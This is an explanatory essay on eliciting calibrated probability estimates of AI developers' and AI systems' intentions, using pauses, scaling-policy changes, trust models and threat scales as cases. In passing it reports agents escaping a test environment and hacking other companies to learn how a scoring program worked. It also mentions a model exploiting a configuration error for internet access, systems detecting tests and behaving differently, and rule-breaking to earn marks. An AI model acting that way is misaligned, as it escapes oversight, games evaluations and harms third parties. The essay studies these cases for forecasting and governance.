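# How to elicit calibrated estimates of what AI developers and AI systems intend

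## What is being estimated, and the terms needed to discuss it

People who depend on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have beliefs about what AI systems and the companies that build them are trying to do. Eliciting calibrated estimates of those intentions means using a planned procedure to ask people for these beliefs as probabilities, and checking how far the probabilities should be trusted. The methods come from decision analysis, psychology and survey research.

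Suppose an official must decide whether to rely on a developer's promise to stop if its model proves unsafe. (A developer is a company or laboratory that builds advanced AI models.) Sixteen developers made such promises when they signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Safety Summit in Seoul, and companies have since published frameworks with capability thresholds that should trigger a response, such as a pause in deployment. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes most of these thresholds as qualitative. A phrase like "meaningful uplift", applied to help with biological weapons, identifies the right worry but doesn't specify when anyone must act, so much depends on how the developer chooses to interpret it.

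The official's decision rests on three separate beliefs. The first is about what the developer wants, specifically whether its leaders would really give up revenue and their lead in order to stop. The second is about what the developer can do, since a company that sincerely intends to stop may lack tests good enough to reveal the danger. The third is about what the system itself will pursue, since even an honest and competent developer could miss the danger in a model that behaves well in tests and differently elsewhere.

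Suppose the official gives an 80% chance that the developer means to stop, a 70% chance that it can stop if it means to, and a 90% chance that the system won't frustrate the attempt, given both. Multiplying these invented numbers gives roughly 50%. A colleague might also reach 50% by doubting only the developer's sincerity and taking the rest for granted. A single figure for "confidence in the promise" hides this difference, though it should lead them to favor different remedies. The colleague wants penalties for breaking the promise, while the official may gain more from paying for independent tests.

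### Intention and capability

An intention, or aim, is what an actor is trying to bring about. Capability is what the actor is able to do. Both differ from what happens, since a developer can intend a safe product and release a dangerous one. Intentions cover means as well as ends. A company may want AI to be safe and plan to achieve that by developing it faster than its less careful rivals. If a questioner asks only about "the developer's intentions", some people will answer about the goal of safety and others about the plan to develop AI faster.

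An AI system is a trained model together with the tools and instructions it runs with. The same model may pursue something else under other instructions, so an estimate should name the system, not just the model. Attributing an aim to a system means claiming that its behaviour steers towards some outcome across varied circumstances. This leaves open whether the system has any experiences.

Evidence about capability is much easier to get than evidence about aims, but it is no substitute for it. Jackson and colleagues treat a model's capabilities as sources of risk, not risks in themselves, because harm also depends on who uses the model and how vulnerable the target is. An official who sees a high score on a hacking benchmark learns that the system could help someone break into a bank, but not whether it would ever try to do so unasked or whether its developer would tolerate that.

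A stakeholder is anyone whose decisions or interests depend on what developers and AI systems do. Stakeholders include the official, the developer's staff, outside researchers, users and the general public. They have different information. An engineer may know how the company's leaders reacted to the last bad test result, while most users know only the product.

### Elicitation and calibration

Elicitation is a planned procedure for getting people to state what they believe, in this case as probabilities. Jackson and colleagues discuss expert elicitation, which they consider valuable where historical and experimental data are scarce. But it is slow, costly and open to cognitive biases, and it usually needs an experienced facilitator. They also say that experts struggle to give informed judgements without some prior data to work from.

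*Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976), a review of the research literature, begins from the view that a probability "expresses a purely internal state", so there is no correct figure to compare it with. If the official says 70% and the developer breaks its promise, that alone does not show that 70% was a bad estimate. But if a judge gives 70% to 10,000 independent propositions and only 25 prove true, the judge's estimates are plainly poor. The judge lacks calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the propositions prove true.

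If a well-calibrated person gives each of twenty statements a 70% probability, about fourteen should prove true. If the statements are independent, the binomial probability of exactly fourteen proving true is only 19%, of twelve to sixteen about 78%, and of ten or fewer about 5%. Twenty statements can therefore reveal only a large calibration error.

For AI developers the shortage is worse, because few of their promises have come due and those few are hardly independent of one another. Adding respondents does not solve this, since five thousand people's answers about one developer's promise can still be checked against only one outcome. Lichtenstein and colleagues warn against asking many people only a few questions, because those few may happen to include several that nearly everyone gets wrong (their example is whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia).

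The official also cannot assume that people are calibrated to begin with. People were overconfident in most of the tasks that Lichtenstein and colleagues reviewed. When experimenters asked for ranges that should miss a quantity's true value only 2% of the time, the ranges typically missed it 20 to 50% of the time. Weather forecasters did much better, perhaps because they had spent years estimating the probability of rain the next day. Probably no one has comparable practice at judging what AI developers want.

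Poor calibration often does little harm. The same review cites earlier work which found that, in most real decisions, fairly large errors barely change the expected gain. The exception is when the probability is close to the point where the best choice changes. Suppose one treatment is better when the chance of a disease is at least 40%, and another is better below that. A doctor who says 45% where a calibrated doctor would have said 35% picks the wrong treatment. The official is in the same position whenever the probability that the developer will stop is close to the point where relying on its promise is no longer the better choice.

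Good calibration is also not enough to make a forecast useful or to prove that the forecaster has expertise. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, imagine a place where it rains on every odd day and never on an even one. One forecaster says 100% on odd days and 0% on even days, while another says 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated over any even number of days, but only the first helps people decide whether to carry an umbrella. The average squared gap between forecast and outcome does distinguish them, because it is 0 for the first forecaster and 0.25 for the second. Foster and Hart also cite an earlier theorem by Foster and Vohra, which shows that a forecaster who knows nothing about weather can follow a procedure that guarantees calibration in the long run, whatever the weather does.

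A third forecaster in the same place might say 75% on the wet days and 25% on the dry ones. This person is miscalibrated but still far more useful than the one who always says 50%, because anybody who notices the pattern can correct the numbers. However, information without calibration can also mislead. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), a study in which people judged images of cells, describes the extreme case, in which a person who is wrong about every cell with complete confidence earns the highest possible score for telling the two kinds apart, because their answers sort the cells perfectly but with the labels reversed.

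Statisticians call this ability to tell cases apart "resolution", as in *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020). People who run forecasting questions use the same word for the rule they later use to declare a question true or false, so "informativeness" is a clearer name for the ability.

People who judge AI developers can do the same thing as the lazy forecaster. Suppose developers as a group keep 60% of their safety promises. Someone who answers 60% for every promise by every company will be calibrated, but will tell the official nothing about the particular company she is asking about.

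### Two uses of the same answers

Say the official has now collected probabilities from three hundred people. She can use them as data about those people, or as evidence about the developer or its system. The method must meet quite different requirements for each use.

When the answers are used as data, they describe what some group believes, such as whether the developer's staff or the public expect the developer to keep its word. Even a false belief can be what she wanted to know, since people act on false beliefs. For this use, the respondents must resemble the group they represent and say what they really think, and the wording must not push them towards an answer. They need not be calibrated, because even bad overconfidence would be a finding about them.

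To serve as evidence, the answers must reflect knowledge of the developer or the system. Whether the respondents resemble the public matters little, and ten well-placed people may be more informative than a thousand others. The official needs some reason to think the respondents know something, ideally a record of calibrated and informative answers to questions whose outcomes she can check. She also needs a question that events could eventually settle. Lichtenstein and colleagues report an older distinction, due to Winkler and Murphy, between two kinds of goodness in probabilities. Probabilities have "normative" goodness when they express the person's true beliefs and obey the axioms of probability, and "substantive" goodness when they contain knowledge of the topic. Evidence about a developer needs this knowledge as well as the honest belief that matters most in data about people.

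O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) object to treating survey respondents as forecasters. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, they surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers in 2024 about their attitudes and concerns. They argue that asking for predictions treats researchers as having privileged access to the truth and masks the diversity and uncertainty normal in science. This is a fair criticism of anyone who presents a median as expert knowledge without asking how well the experts forecast. It applies less to probabilities themselves, because an answer of 50% expresses uncertainty, and answers ranging from 5% to 95% show diversity if the full set is published.

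A deeper worry about using such answers as evidence is that perhaps nobody can know a powerful actor's intentions. Rosato (2014), in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers*, argued that neither the domestic characteristics of states nor their behaviour is a reliable basis for judging what they intend. If the same held for AI developers and systems, the best anyone could offer would be a base rate, and only the data about people would remain usable. Rosato's claim is contested, and Glaser, Kydd and colleagues (2015) responded to it in *Correspondence*, in the same journal.

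It probably carries over to AI only in part. A tester can run one AI system thousands of times under controlled conditions, which nobody can do with a great power, and a developer has employees who leave and documents that a court may demand. But experts at a workshop reported by Jackson and colleagues raised the problem of evaluation awareness, in which a system may detect a test and behave accordingly. Forecasts of AI catastrophe are also hard to check because, unlike floods, the catastrophes that most concern risk modellers have not occurred. Waiting for one to test the forecasts against would defeat the purpose, so any record of calibration has to come from questions about smaller events that resolve sooner.

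### What surveys about AI ask instead

According to O'Donovan and colleagues, most surveys of AI researchers ask for predictions, such as when the technology will pass some threshold or how probable a catastrophe is. Surveys of the public tend to ask about attitudes. The public opinion chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) compiles many of the larger ones. The polling company Ipsos asked adults in 30 countries whether AI products make them nervous or excited, and whether the benefits exceed the drawbacks. Pew Research Center asked whom people trust to regulate AI. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and the public for numerical forecasts, including accuracy on hard mathematics problems and the share of ride-hailing trips in driverless cars.

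A forecast of when machines will reach a given capability does not give a probability about their aims. Someone who expects machines to match human experts by 2030 may expect them to be either obedient or treacherous.

An estimate of the probability of catastrophe depends partly on beliefs about AI systems' aims, but nobody can infer those beliefs from the estimate alone. The 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, for example, asked 2,778 researchers about human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Three people could each answer 10% to such a question for unrelated reasons. One thinks it 50% likely that some future system will have harmful aims, and 20% likely that such a system would succeed. Another thinks harmful aims are only 10% likely but that a system with them would certainly succeed. The third expects no AI system to have harmful aims, but fears that terrorists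 will use a helpful AI system.

Attitude questions fail in a different way, because people may be nervous for any reason. Ipsos also asked whether people trust that companies using AI will protect their personal data. This is closer to a question about intent, since the answer depends partly on what companies want. But someone who says no may doubt the companies' goodwill or only their ability to keep data secure. An answer of "agree" also doesn't give a probability.

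Open questions get closer to motives. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers what one thing most worried them about AI, one respondent mentioned "profit-hungry corporations". Counting such replies shows how often a worry comes first, but not how likely people think it is. A researcher may be quite certain that a company puts profit before safety and still worry more about fake news.

### The steps of the procedure

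To turn a vague belief about a developer or a system into a probability the official can use, someone has to take the following steps in order.

1. Name the actor and the aim, and turn the aim into a statement that later events could support or undermine, with a date attached.
2. Ask separately about trust and about the harm that people expect, so that neither passes for a judgement of intention.
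3. Choose the wording and the answer scale, and test whether a different wording changes the answers.
4. Decide whom to ask. The choice depends on whether the answers will serve as data about a group or as evidence about the developer or system.
5. Collect the probabilities under rules that reward honest answers, and check the respondents' calibration on questions that events or a later panel will settle.
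6. Combine the answers into one estimate if they are to serve as evidence. If they are to serve as data about the respondents, report the whole spread.

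## Turning an aim into a question that evidence can answer

No event could settle whether a developer "puts safety before speed", because its admirers and critics can each explain almost anything it does in a way that fits their view. To get the narrower claim she needs, the official can list the other aims the developer might have, work out what she would expect to see under each aim, and ask people about those observable things.

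Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a good case to practise on because it withdrew a promise to pause training. In September 2023 it published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's safety procedures could not keep up. Anthropic left that commitment out of version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026.

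### Naming the rival aims

In the introduction to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic defended the change as a response to competition. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) added that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that governments had moved slowly, and that a single company might be unable to implement the strictest safeguards. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credited Anthropic with admitting the change in advance, but he thought the company had broken promises that people relied on and had made its future promises harder to trust.

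At least three aims fit these facts. A safety-first company would give up its lead rather than release a model it judged too dangerous. A lead-first company also wants AI to turn out safe, but believes this requires it to stay in the lead, so it won't let itself fall behind. A profit-first company takes precautions when they are cheap or unavoidable. "Safety outranks speed" is true only of the safety-first company, though the lead-first company could say it sincerely.

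The official then writes down how likely various events would be under each aim. All the figures in this table are invented.

| Event | Safety first | Lead first | Profit first |
|---|---|---|---|
| It pauses training of a new model within a year | 80% | 60% | 20% |
| It drops a promise to pause | 20% | 70% | 70% |
| It pauses, if its own agents have just hacked another company | 95% | 95% | 85% |
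| It keeps a pause going, if a rival has just released a stronger model | 60% | 10% | 5% |

An indicator is an observable event that is more likely under one aim than under another. Its diagnostic value depends on the ratio between the figures in a row, not their size. On these numbers, dropping the promise is evidence against a safety-first aim, but it doesn't help the official judge whether the company is lead-first or profit-first.

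Even the 20% in that row is debatable. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI, point out that the old promise had an escape clause, which at first covered only an "extreme emergency" such as a reckless rival on course for catastrophe. The second version broadened the clause, so that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent ones. Williams and Freund also say the old policy gave Anthropic a perverse incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive measures or a pause. A safety-first company might want to remove that incentive, and anyone who finds this persuasive would raise the 20%.

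### Fixing the date and the source

"Will Anthropic pause?" is a bad question, even though it asks about an event, because it doesn't specify what would be paused. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay of at least six weeks. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that he had delayed training of the company's next model. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) described a delay to the public release, with limits on how employees could use the model. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) described a pause in the general release of new advanced models. A forecaster who had given 90% to a pause in training would score well or badly depending on which article the organisers read.

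The organisers can avoid this by naming a primary document as the source and stating which activity must stop and for how long. OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 show how much these details matter. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned run remained on hold while smaller-scale training continued. It paused again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. That pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. A question about a pause of at least 14 days in reinforcement learning would resolve as "yes" for August and "no" for September, while a question about a halt to all training would have resolved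 as "no" in August.

The date on which a question is settled can also cause errors. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI restarted training on October 1 but didn't announce it until October 23. Anyone who had to decide on October 15 whether training had restarted would probably have got it wrong. The same report says that METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had not verified the repairs OpenAI told them it had made. Outsiders often have only the developer's account of what it did, so a question should specify whether that account is enough to settle it.

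Even a question about a written policy needs to specify the version, because the policy can change quickly. Anthropic's policy reached version 3.4 by July 8, 2026, less than five months after version 3.0 took effect. Anthropic keeps a convenient public history of the policy and marks the changes in most new versions.

Some developers publish goals that are nearly ready to use as questions. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* includes the goal of building an internal method for finding ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The method had to be at least as effective as the combined efforts of all the participants in Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find such weaknesses. The company set a deadline of January 1, 2027, stated "moderate confidence" that it would succeed, and recorded the goal as complete on October 6, 2026. Asking whether Anthropic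 would meet the deadline would have been a decent test of forecasters' calibration, although Anthropic graded itself. The answer would have revealed little about the company's aims, because success depended on skill as well as intent, and a company that put profit first would also want safeguards that work.

The November delay is a better indicator. Amodei said the company could extend it if progress on safety and security was unsatisfactory by January. The official could ask, "By January 31, 2027, will Anthropic state on its website that it has extended the delay in training its next model beyond the six weeks announced on November 30, 2026?" Everyone would know what counts as a yes, but she would still need to test whether other wordings change people's answers.

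### How far one pause should move her

Suppose the official starts at 50% for "safety outranks speed" and divides the other 50% equally between the lead-first and profit-first aims. If safety outranks speed, a pause within the year is 80% likely. If it doesn't, a pause is 40% likely, the average of the 60% and 20% in the table. The company pauses. Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis after new evidence, yields

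(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.4 / 0.6, or about 67%.

The pause was twice as likely under one hypothesis as under the other, so it doubles the odds from 1:1 to 2:1. If the year had passed without a pause, the same calculation would have lowered her estimate to 25%. This result holds only if the table already allows for the chance that no reason to pause would arise. If she knows that none did, the lack of a pause should hardly change her estimate.

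The probability of the profit-first aim falls from 25% to about 8%, but the probability of the lead-first aim stays at exactly 25%. The official has learned that the company probably cares about something besides profit, but has learned much less about whether it would ever accept losing its lead.

The answer also depends on the conditional probabilities people supply. If a company that doesn't put safety first were 60% likely to pause instead of 40%, the posterior would be 57%, and if it were 30% likely, the posterior would be 73%. Jackson and colleagues note that experts find such inputs hard to judge, so the official should collect estimates from several people and check whether her decision would be the same under each person's estimates.

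### Acts that any developer might take

A pause is weaker evidence when the developer had little choice. If a law requires every developer to stop, a stop is equally likely under all three aims, so the probability stays at 50%. The same goes for a company that halts a training run because it can't pay for the chips.

Law doesn't seem to explain OpenAI's decision in August to slow the release of its Astra model. In Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), a White House official says that the company told the administration about the delay voluntarily. Security explains much more. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that in July OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI also had preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical"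 level of hacking ability under its own safety framework. Even a company that cared only about money would have wanted to stop its agents from attacking anyone else. The table's figures for a pause after such a hack raise the official's 50% to only 51%.

Anthropic behaved similarly. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that the company had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own. Williams and Freund had thought Anthropic unlikely to pause even under its old promise, but it paused about six months after dropping that promise. Two developers are a small sample, but their behaviour fits the view that a serious incident leads to a pause almost regardless of what the company wants.

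Counting repeated pauses as independent evidence makes the error worse. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* called the September pause the second in three months. If each pause doubled the odds, two would raise the official's estimate from 50% to 80%. But both followed failures to contain the company's agents, so she learns little from the second.

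An expensive act is evidence of a company's aims only if a company with other aims would not have done it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes significant costs and delays to research, and monitoring that added an estimated 20% to the computing bill for the activity it covered. A company that put profit first might accept the same losses if it feared lawsuits or the theft of its models more.

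Anthropic's November delay seems more informative because Amodei said that no incident had triggered it, but the company had just listed its shares, safety campaigners were protesting outside its offices, and an election campaign had shown widespread anger at AI. According to Nolan, the shares rose roughly 7% after the announcement. This weakens the assumption that a delay must hurt the company, but it doesn't prove that the delay was a commercial move. Judging the leaders' aims requires knowing what they expected to lose when they decided, and they may have expected the shares to fall. At the same time as the delay, Amodei announced the transfer of more than 100 further employees out of the teams that build the models, which may be better evidence of the company's aims. If those employees stay away, a company in a hurry would be without people it needs for much longer than six weeks.

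### Whose aim it is

So far "the company" has stood for a single actor, but people inside and around it want different things. Amodei says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and that it would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Several of its safety researchers have left, and some of them accuse it of pushing the industry towards AI that builds its own successors. Investors bought more shares on the day of the delay, probably for different reasons.

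The official should name whoever controls the decision she cares about. Under the scaling policy, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body within the company's governance. An engineer's private convictions matter to such a decision only if the engineer can persuade those people or make things harder for them by leaving.

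People also join and leave organisations. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, was not at Anthropic when the company made the original commitments. An estimate of what "Anthropic" intended in 2023 could have been right about the people then in charge and still have failed as a forecast for 2026. The official should ask about a particular person only if she wants to know about that person. To find out what the organisation will do, she should ask about its decision and let respondents allow for resignations, new owners and changes of mind.

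### Adding conditions

The best way to tell whether a company puts safety or its lead first is to find out what it would do if being careful meant losing. That situation may not arise for years, so the official can ask forecasters a conditional question: if a rival takes the lead, will the developer still hold back a model it considers unsafe? Forecasters give a probability assuming that a rival does take the lead. If none does, the organisers cancel the question without scoring it.

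Anthropic's policy has a similar structure. If the company has a clear lead with a highly capable model, roughly one that could squeeze two years of past AI progress into one, it promises to delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. This promise lapses once the company no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all competitors with models that capable have strong safety measures, Anthropic promises to match or exceed those measures and to delay for as long as that takes. The policy contains no such promise for the case where a rival with poor safeguards pulls ahead. In July the contents list of version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still included the appendix on competitors. Liberal.gr's *Η OpenAI θα αλλάξει τους μηχανισμούς ασφαλείας*, a Greek news report from April 2025, quotes OpenAI as saying it might adjust its own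 requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and that it would acknowledge this publicly.

The official shouldn't copy these conditions word for word, because they depend on what Anthropic believes about its own lead. She could instead choose a public ranking of models, a date to check it, and a margin that counts as a lead. Then she could ask for two probabilities, one if Anthropic leads on that date and one if a rival does. Someone who answers 70% and 65% expects the company to be careful whichever company leads, while someone who answers 70% and 15% thinks its caution depends on being ahead.

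A developer that pauses may lose its lead because it paused, so the futures in which a rival leads will include a disproportionate number in which the developer paused. A respondent who reasons correctly could therefore give a high probability for reasons unrelated to how the developer reacts to losing its lead. The official can reduce this problem by checking the ranking before the period in which the developer must decide, and by asking separately about cases in which it had already paused.

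If the company in the Bayes example paused, and stayed paused after a rival released a stronger model, the last row of the table would raise the official's estimate from 67% to 93%. If the company resumed after the release, her estimate would fall to 47%. Few other indicators she could watch would change it as much, though the calculation treats the initial pause and the later choice to continue or resume as independent once the aim is known.

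### What an aim means for an AI system

With developers the argument is about which aims they have. With AI systems people also disagree about whether there are any aims to find.

Under the philosopher Daniel Dennett's generous test, something is an intentional system if its behaviour can be predicted well and in detail by treating it as an agent with beliefs and desires. People take this "intentional stance" when they predict a chess computer's moves by assuming that it wants to win. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) expects many people to find the test too "interpretivist", since it seems to make agency depend on the observer. In his own version, the test is whether there are good explanatory reasons to view a system as an agent. He also rejects the objection that a computer is only a machine, on the grounds that human cells are mindless mechanisms too.

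*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward et al., 2024) gives a formal definition of intention using causal models, which set out how an agent's decision affects other variables and, through them, its payoff. Roughly, an agent acts in order to bring about an outcome if some other action would have served it just as well had the outcome been guaranteed anyway. For example, a delivery robot that makes a detour past a charging point does so in order to charge if the direct route would have been just as good with a full battery. The definition depends much less on the observer's point of view than Dennett's test does, but applying it requires knowing or estimating what the agent is optimising, which is often what is in dispute.

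Others deny that current models intend anything. On this view, a language model only produces text that resembles its training data, even when it writes out a plan to deceive someone. Luciano Floridi, according to List, holds the milder position that today's systems display a new form of agency without human-like intelligence.

The official can avoid this dispute by asking, "In 200 test runs where the system can get full marks only by breaking a stated rule, how often will it break the rule?" She then asks for the rate when the marks are guaranteed in advance, when breaking the rule takes more effort, and when the system has reason to think that nobody is watching. Suppose it breaks the rule in 40% of the ordinary runs and in 2% of those with guaranteed marks. A follower of Dennett would say that it wanted the marks, and Ward's definition supports the same reading. Someone who denies that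 models have intentions would call it a pattern learned in training. All of them could have forecast the two percentages, and the official can score their forecasts against the same results. The pattern matters for her purposes because it helps predict what the system will do in her department. Evaluation awareness is still the main weakness of this approach.

Investigators sometimes have to infer an aim from records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR inferred that OpenAI's agents had apparently attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how their test's scoring program worked. Such records can mislead, and according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, 7% of the transcripts examined were spoofed. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*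 reports that METR also wants investigators of such incidents to find out whether the agents would have done something more severe in other circumstances. Records of a single incident can suggest an answer, but rerunning the situation with changes would be a much better way to find out.

### Whether anyone can know

Rosato claims that states cannot reliably read one another's intentions. If he is right, and the same holds for developers, the figures within each row of the official's table are nearly equal, because a company with bad aims has good reasons to imitate one with good aims. Whatever the official observes should therefore barely change her estimate.

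Some rows do have a likelihood ratio near one, as the pauses after hacking incidents suggest. Giving up the lead to a rival should be harder to fake, because a company that did it insincerely would still lose the lead it wanted. But nobody has measured these ratios for AI developers, and the strongest indicators may never occur. Rosato's argument is therefore a good reason to update modestly, but it doesn't show that every ratio is one.

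Yarhi-Milo's *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013) examines which indicators observers actually use to judge an adversary's intentions. She used about 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to study how Britain assessed Nazi Germany before the Second World War and how the United States assessed the Soviet Union under Presidents Carter and Reagan. Political leaders tended to rely on their own theories and on vivid information, and sometimes ignored costly actions by the adversary. Intelligence agencies concentrated on the adversary's weapons, the subject they knew best.

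This is consistent with Rosato's argument, since people can use an uninformative indicator for decades. But it adds a separate problem, that observers may overlook informative indicators where they exist. With AI, an official who has had dinner with a chief executive may trust her impression of him over the company's conduct, while a technical evaluator may infer hostile aims from a high score on a hacking test.

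One protection is to have people with different jobs fill in the table separately, before the events happen. An official who wrote 95% and 85% next to "pauses after a hack" in June will find it harder to persuade herself in August that the pause proved the company was sincere.

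## Measuring trust and perceived threat separately

When the official asks people about a company's aims, some will answer with their general opinion of the company. An engineer who considers it incompetent may give a low probability that it will pause, even though she doesn't doubt its good faith. Others may infer a model's aims from its skill at hacking. To measure intention alone, the official needs separate questions about trust, ability and expected harm, and some way to check that respondents distinguished between them.

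### What trust contains

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party. In the model, this willingness depends on beliefs about the other party's ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is competence in a particular domain, benevolence is how much the party wants to do good to the person trusting it, and integrity is adherence to principles that person finds acceptable. People also differ in how readily they trust anybody.

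Only benevolence and integrity concern aims, and a developer can have one without the other. A developer may care nothing for the official's department and still honour every contract, so she can rely on it for whatever the contract covers. The lead-first company described earlier wants AI to turn out well for her and everyone else, but it might break a promise to her if keeping it meant falling behind.

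The question "How much do you trust this company?" mixes beliefs about the company's intentions with beliefs about its ability, and the answer also depends on the respondent's temperament. *The Effect of the Performance Appraisal System on Trust for Management* (Mayer and Davis, 1999) studied employees over 14 months and found that a more acceptable appraisal system raised their trust in top management by changing their beliefs about the managers' ability, benevolence and integrity. A trust score alone would not have shown which of these beliefs had changed. Similarly, users' trust in an AI developer may rise because they think better of its engineers, even if their view of its leaders' priorities hasn't changed.

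Trust also depends on the stakes. The official might give a 95% chance that a developer means well and still refuse to let its system run the payroll, because a 5% chance that it doesn't is too high. She can ask about willingness to rely on the system directly ("Would you let this system approve payments without a human check?"), but she shouldn't treat the answer as a probability about anyone's aims.

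### Threat as capability times intent

The political scientist J. David Singer (1958), in *Threat-Perception and the Armament-Tension Dilemma*, proposed a similar breakdown for the threat that one state sees in another:

perceived threat = estimated capability × estimated intent

A neighbour is not much of a threat if it has a large army but no wish to attack, or if it is hostile but has no army. *Deterrence and Perception*, an article on how states interpret one another's threats, also separates beliefs about how much harm a state can inflict from beliefs about how likely it is to do so. Deterrence can fail if the two sides disagree about either. According to the article, judging what counts as harm is generally easier than estimating whether anyone will carry out a threat.

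Suppose one respondent thinks there is a 10% chance that an AI system has a hostile aim, and an 80% chance that it could do serious harm if it had one. Another thinks a hostile aim is 80% likely, but sees only a 10% chance that the system could do serious harm. Both put the chance that the system is hostile and able to do serious harm at 8%. An official who asks only "How worried are you about this system?" may well get the same answer from both.

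But they would disagree about next year's version. If the new system had a 90% chance of being able to do serious harm, the respondent who thinks it is probably friendly would raise their estimate from 8% to 9%, and the one who thinks it is probably hostile would raise theirs from 8% to 72%. The same arithmetic makes trends in public worry hard to interpret. Worry could double because people had doubled their estimate of what AI can do, while their opinion of its aims, or of its makers' aims, had not changed.

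The official also has to multiply each respondent's two probabilities before she averages across respondents. If half her respondents hold each of these views, the average probability is 45% for a hostile aim and 45% for capability. Multiplying those averages gives about 20%, though no respondent puts the risk above 8%.

### Harm without hostility

Singer's product is zero whenever the intent is zero. This is a serious gap for AI, because a developer or a system can do a lot of damage without wanting to. Suppose an AI system leaks the department's records. There are at least four explanations, starting with the developer:

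- Malice: its leaders wanted the records to get out, perhaps to damage the government or to sell them.
- Indifference: they knew that a leak was likely and released the system anyway, because a repair would have delayed sales.
- Negligence: they wanted to prevent leaks but failed to run a test that any careful company would have run.
- Loss of control: they ran every test anyone knew how to run, and the system still found a way round the safeguards.

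If the developer is malicious, the official's best protection is to keep it away from the records, because a company that wants a leak will look for ways around any rule. A large enough fine may work on an indifferent company by making it more profitable to prevent leaks than to risk them. A fine would probably do less for a negligent company, which already wants to avoid leaks. Compulsory tests and an outside audit may help it more. If the developer took every known precaution and still lost control, neither fines nor audits will help much, and the department has to wait for better methods or use the system only where a leak would not matter.

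Loss of control describes the developer's situation but not what the system was trying to do. METR inferred that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how a scoring program worked. If this is correct, the agents were indifferent to the damage, not malicious. For OpenAI, the attack was negligence if a careful company would have secured the test environment better, and loss of control otherwise. The official therefore needs to go through the causes once for the developer and once for the system.

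She can collect these judgements as probabilities by first asking how likely a serious leak is before some date. Then she asks respondents to suppose that it has happened and to divide 100% among the four explanations. Suppose someone gives the leak a 20% chance and assigns 5% to malice, 45% to indifference, 30% to negligence and 20% to loss of control. Their overall probabilities of a leak from each cause are then 1%, 9%, 6% and 4%. Only the figures for malice and indifference are about bad priorities. The line between indifference and negligence depends on what the leaders knew, so an inquiry with access to their emails might have to settle it.

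### What existing questionnaires measure

Kieslich, Lünich and Marcinkowski (2020), in *The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)*, developed a questionnaire to measure how threatening people find AI systems that perform particular functions. In autumn 2019 they gave it to 891 members of a German online panel, which was not representative of the country. Each respondent considered one field (medicine, hiring or lending) and rated the threat from twelve kinds of AI application on a scale from 1 to 5. Three items covered recognition ("detect", "record" and "identify" diseases, for instance), and three each covered prediction, recommendation and decision-making.

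Threat ratings averaged 1.8 for applications that detect diseases, 2.3 for those that recommend a treatment and 4.0 for those that decide on one. The obvious difference is that no doctor can overrule a system that decides. The wording doesn't imply that such a system is cleverer than one that recommends, or that it has worse aims. Kieslich and colleagues suspect that the loss of human autonomy explains the high ratings, though they did not test this. None of the twelve items concerns a system's aims or mentions a developer.

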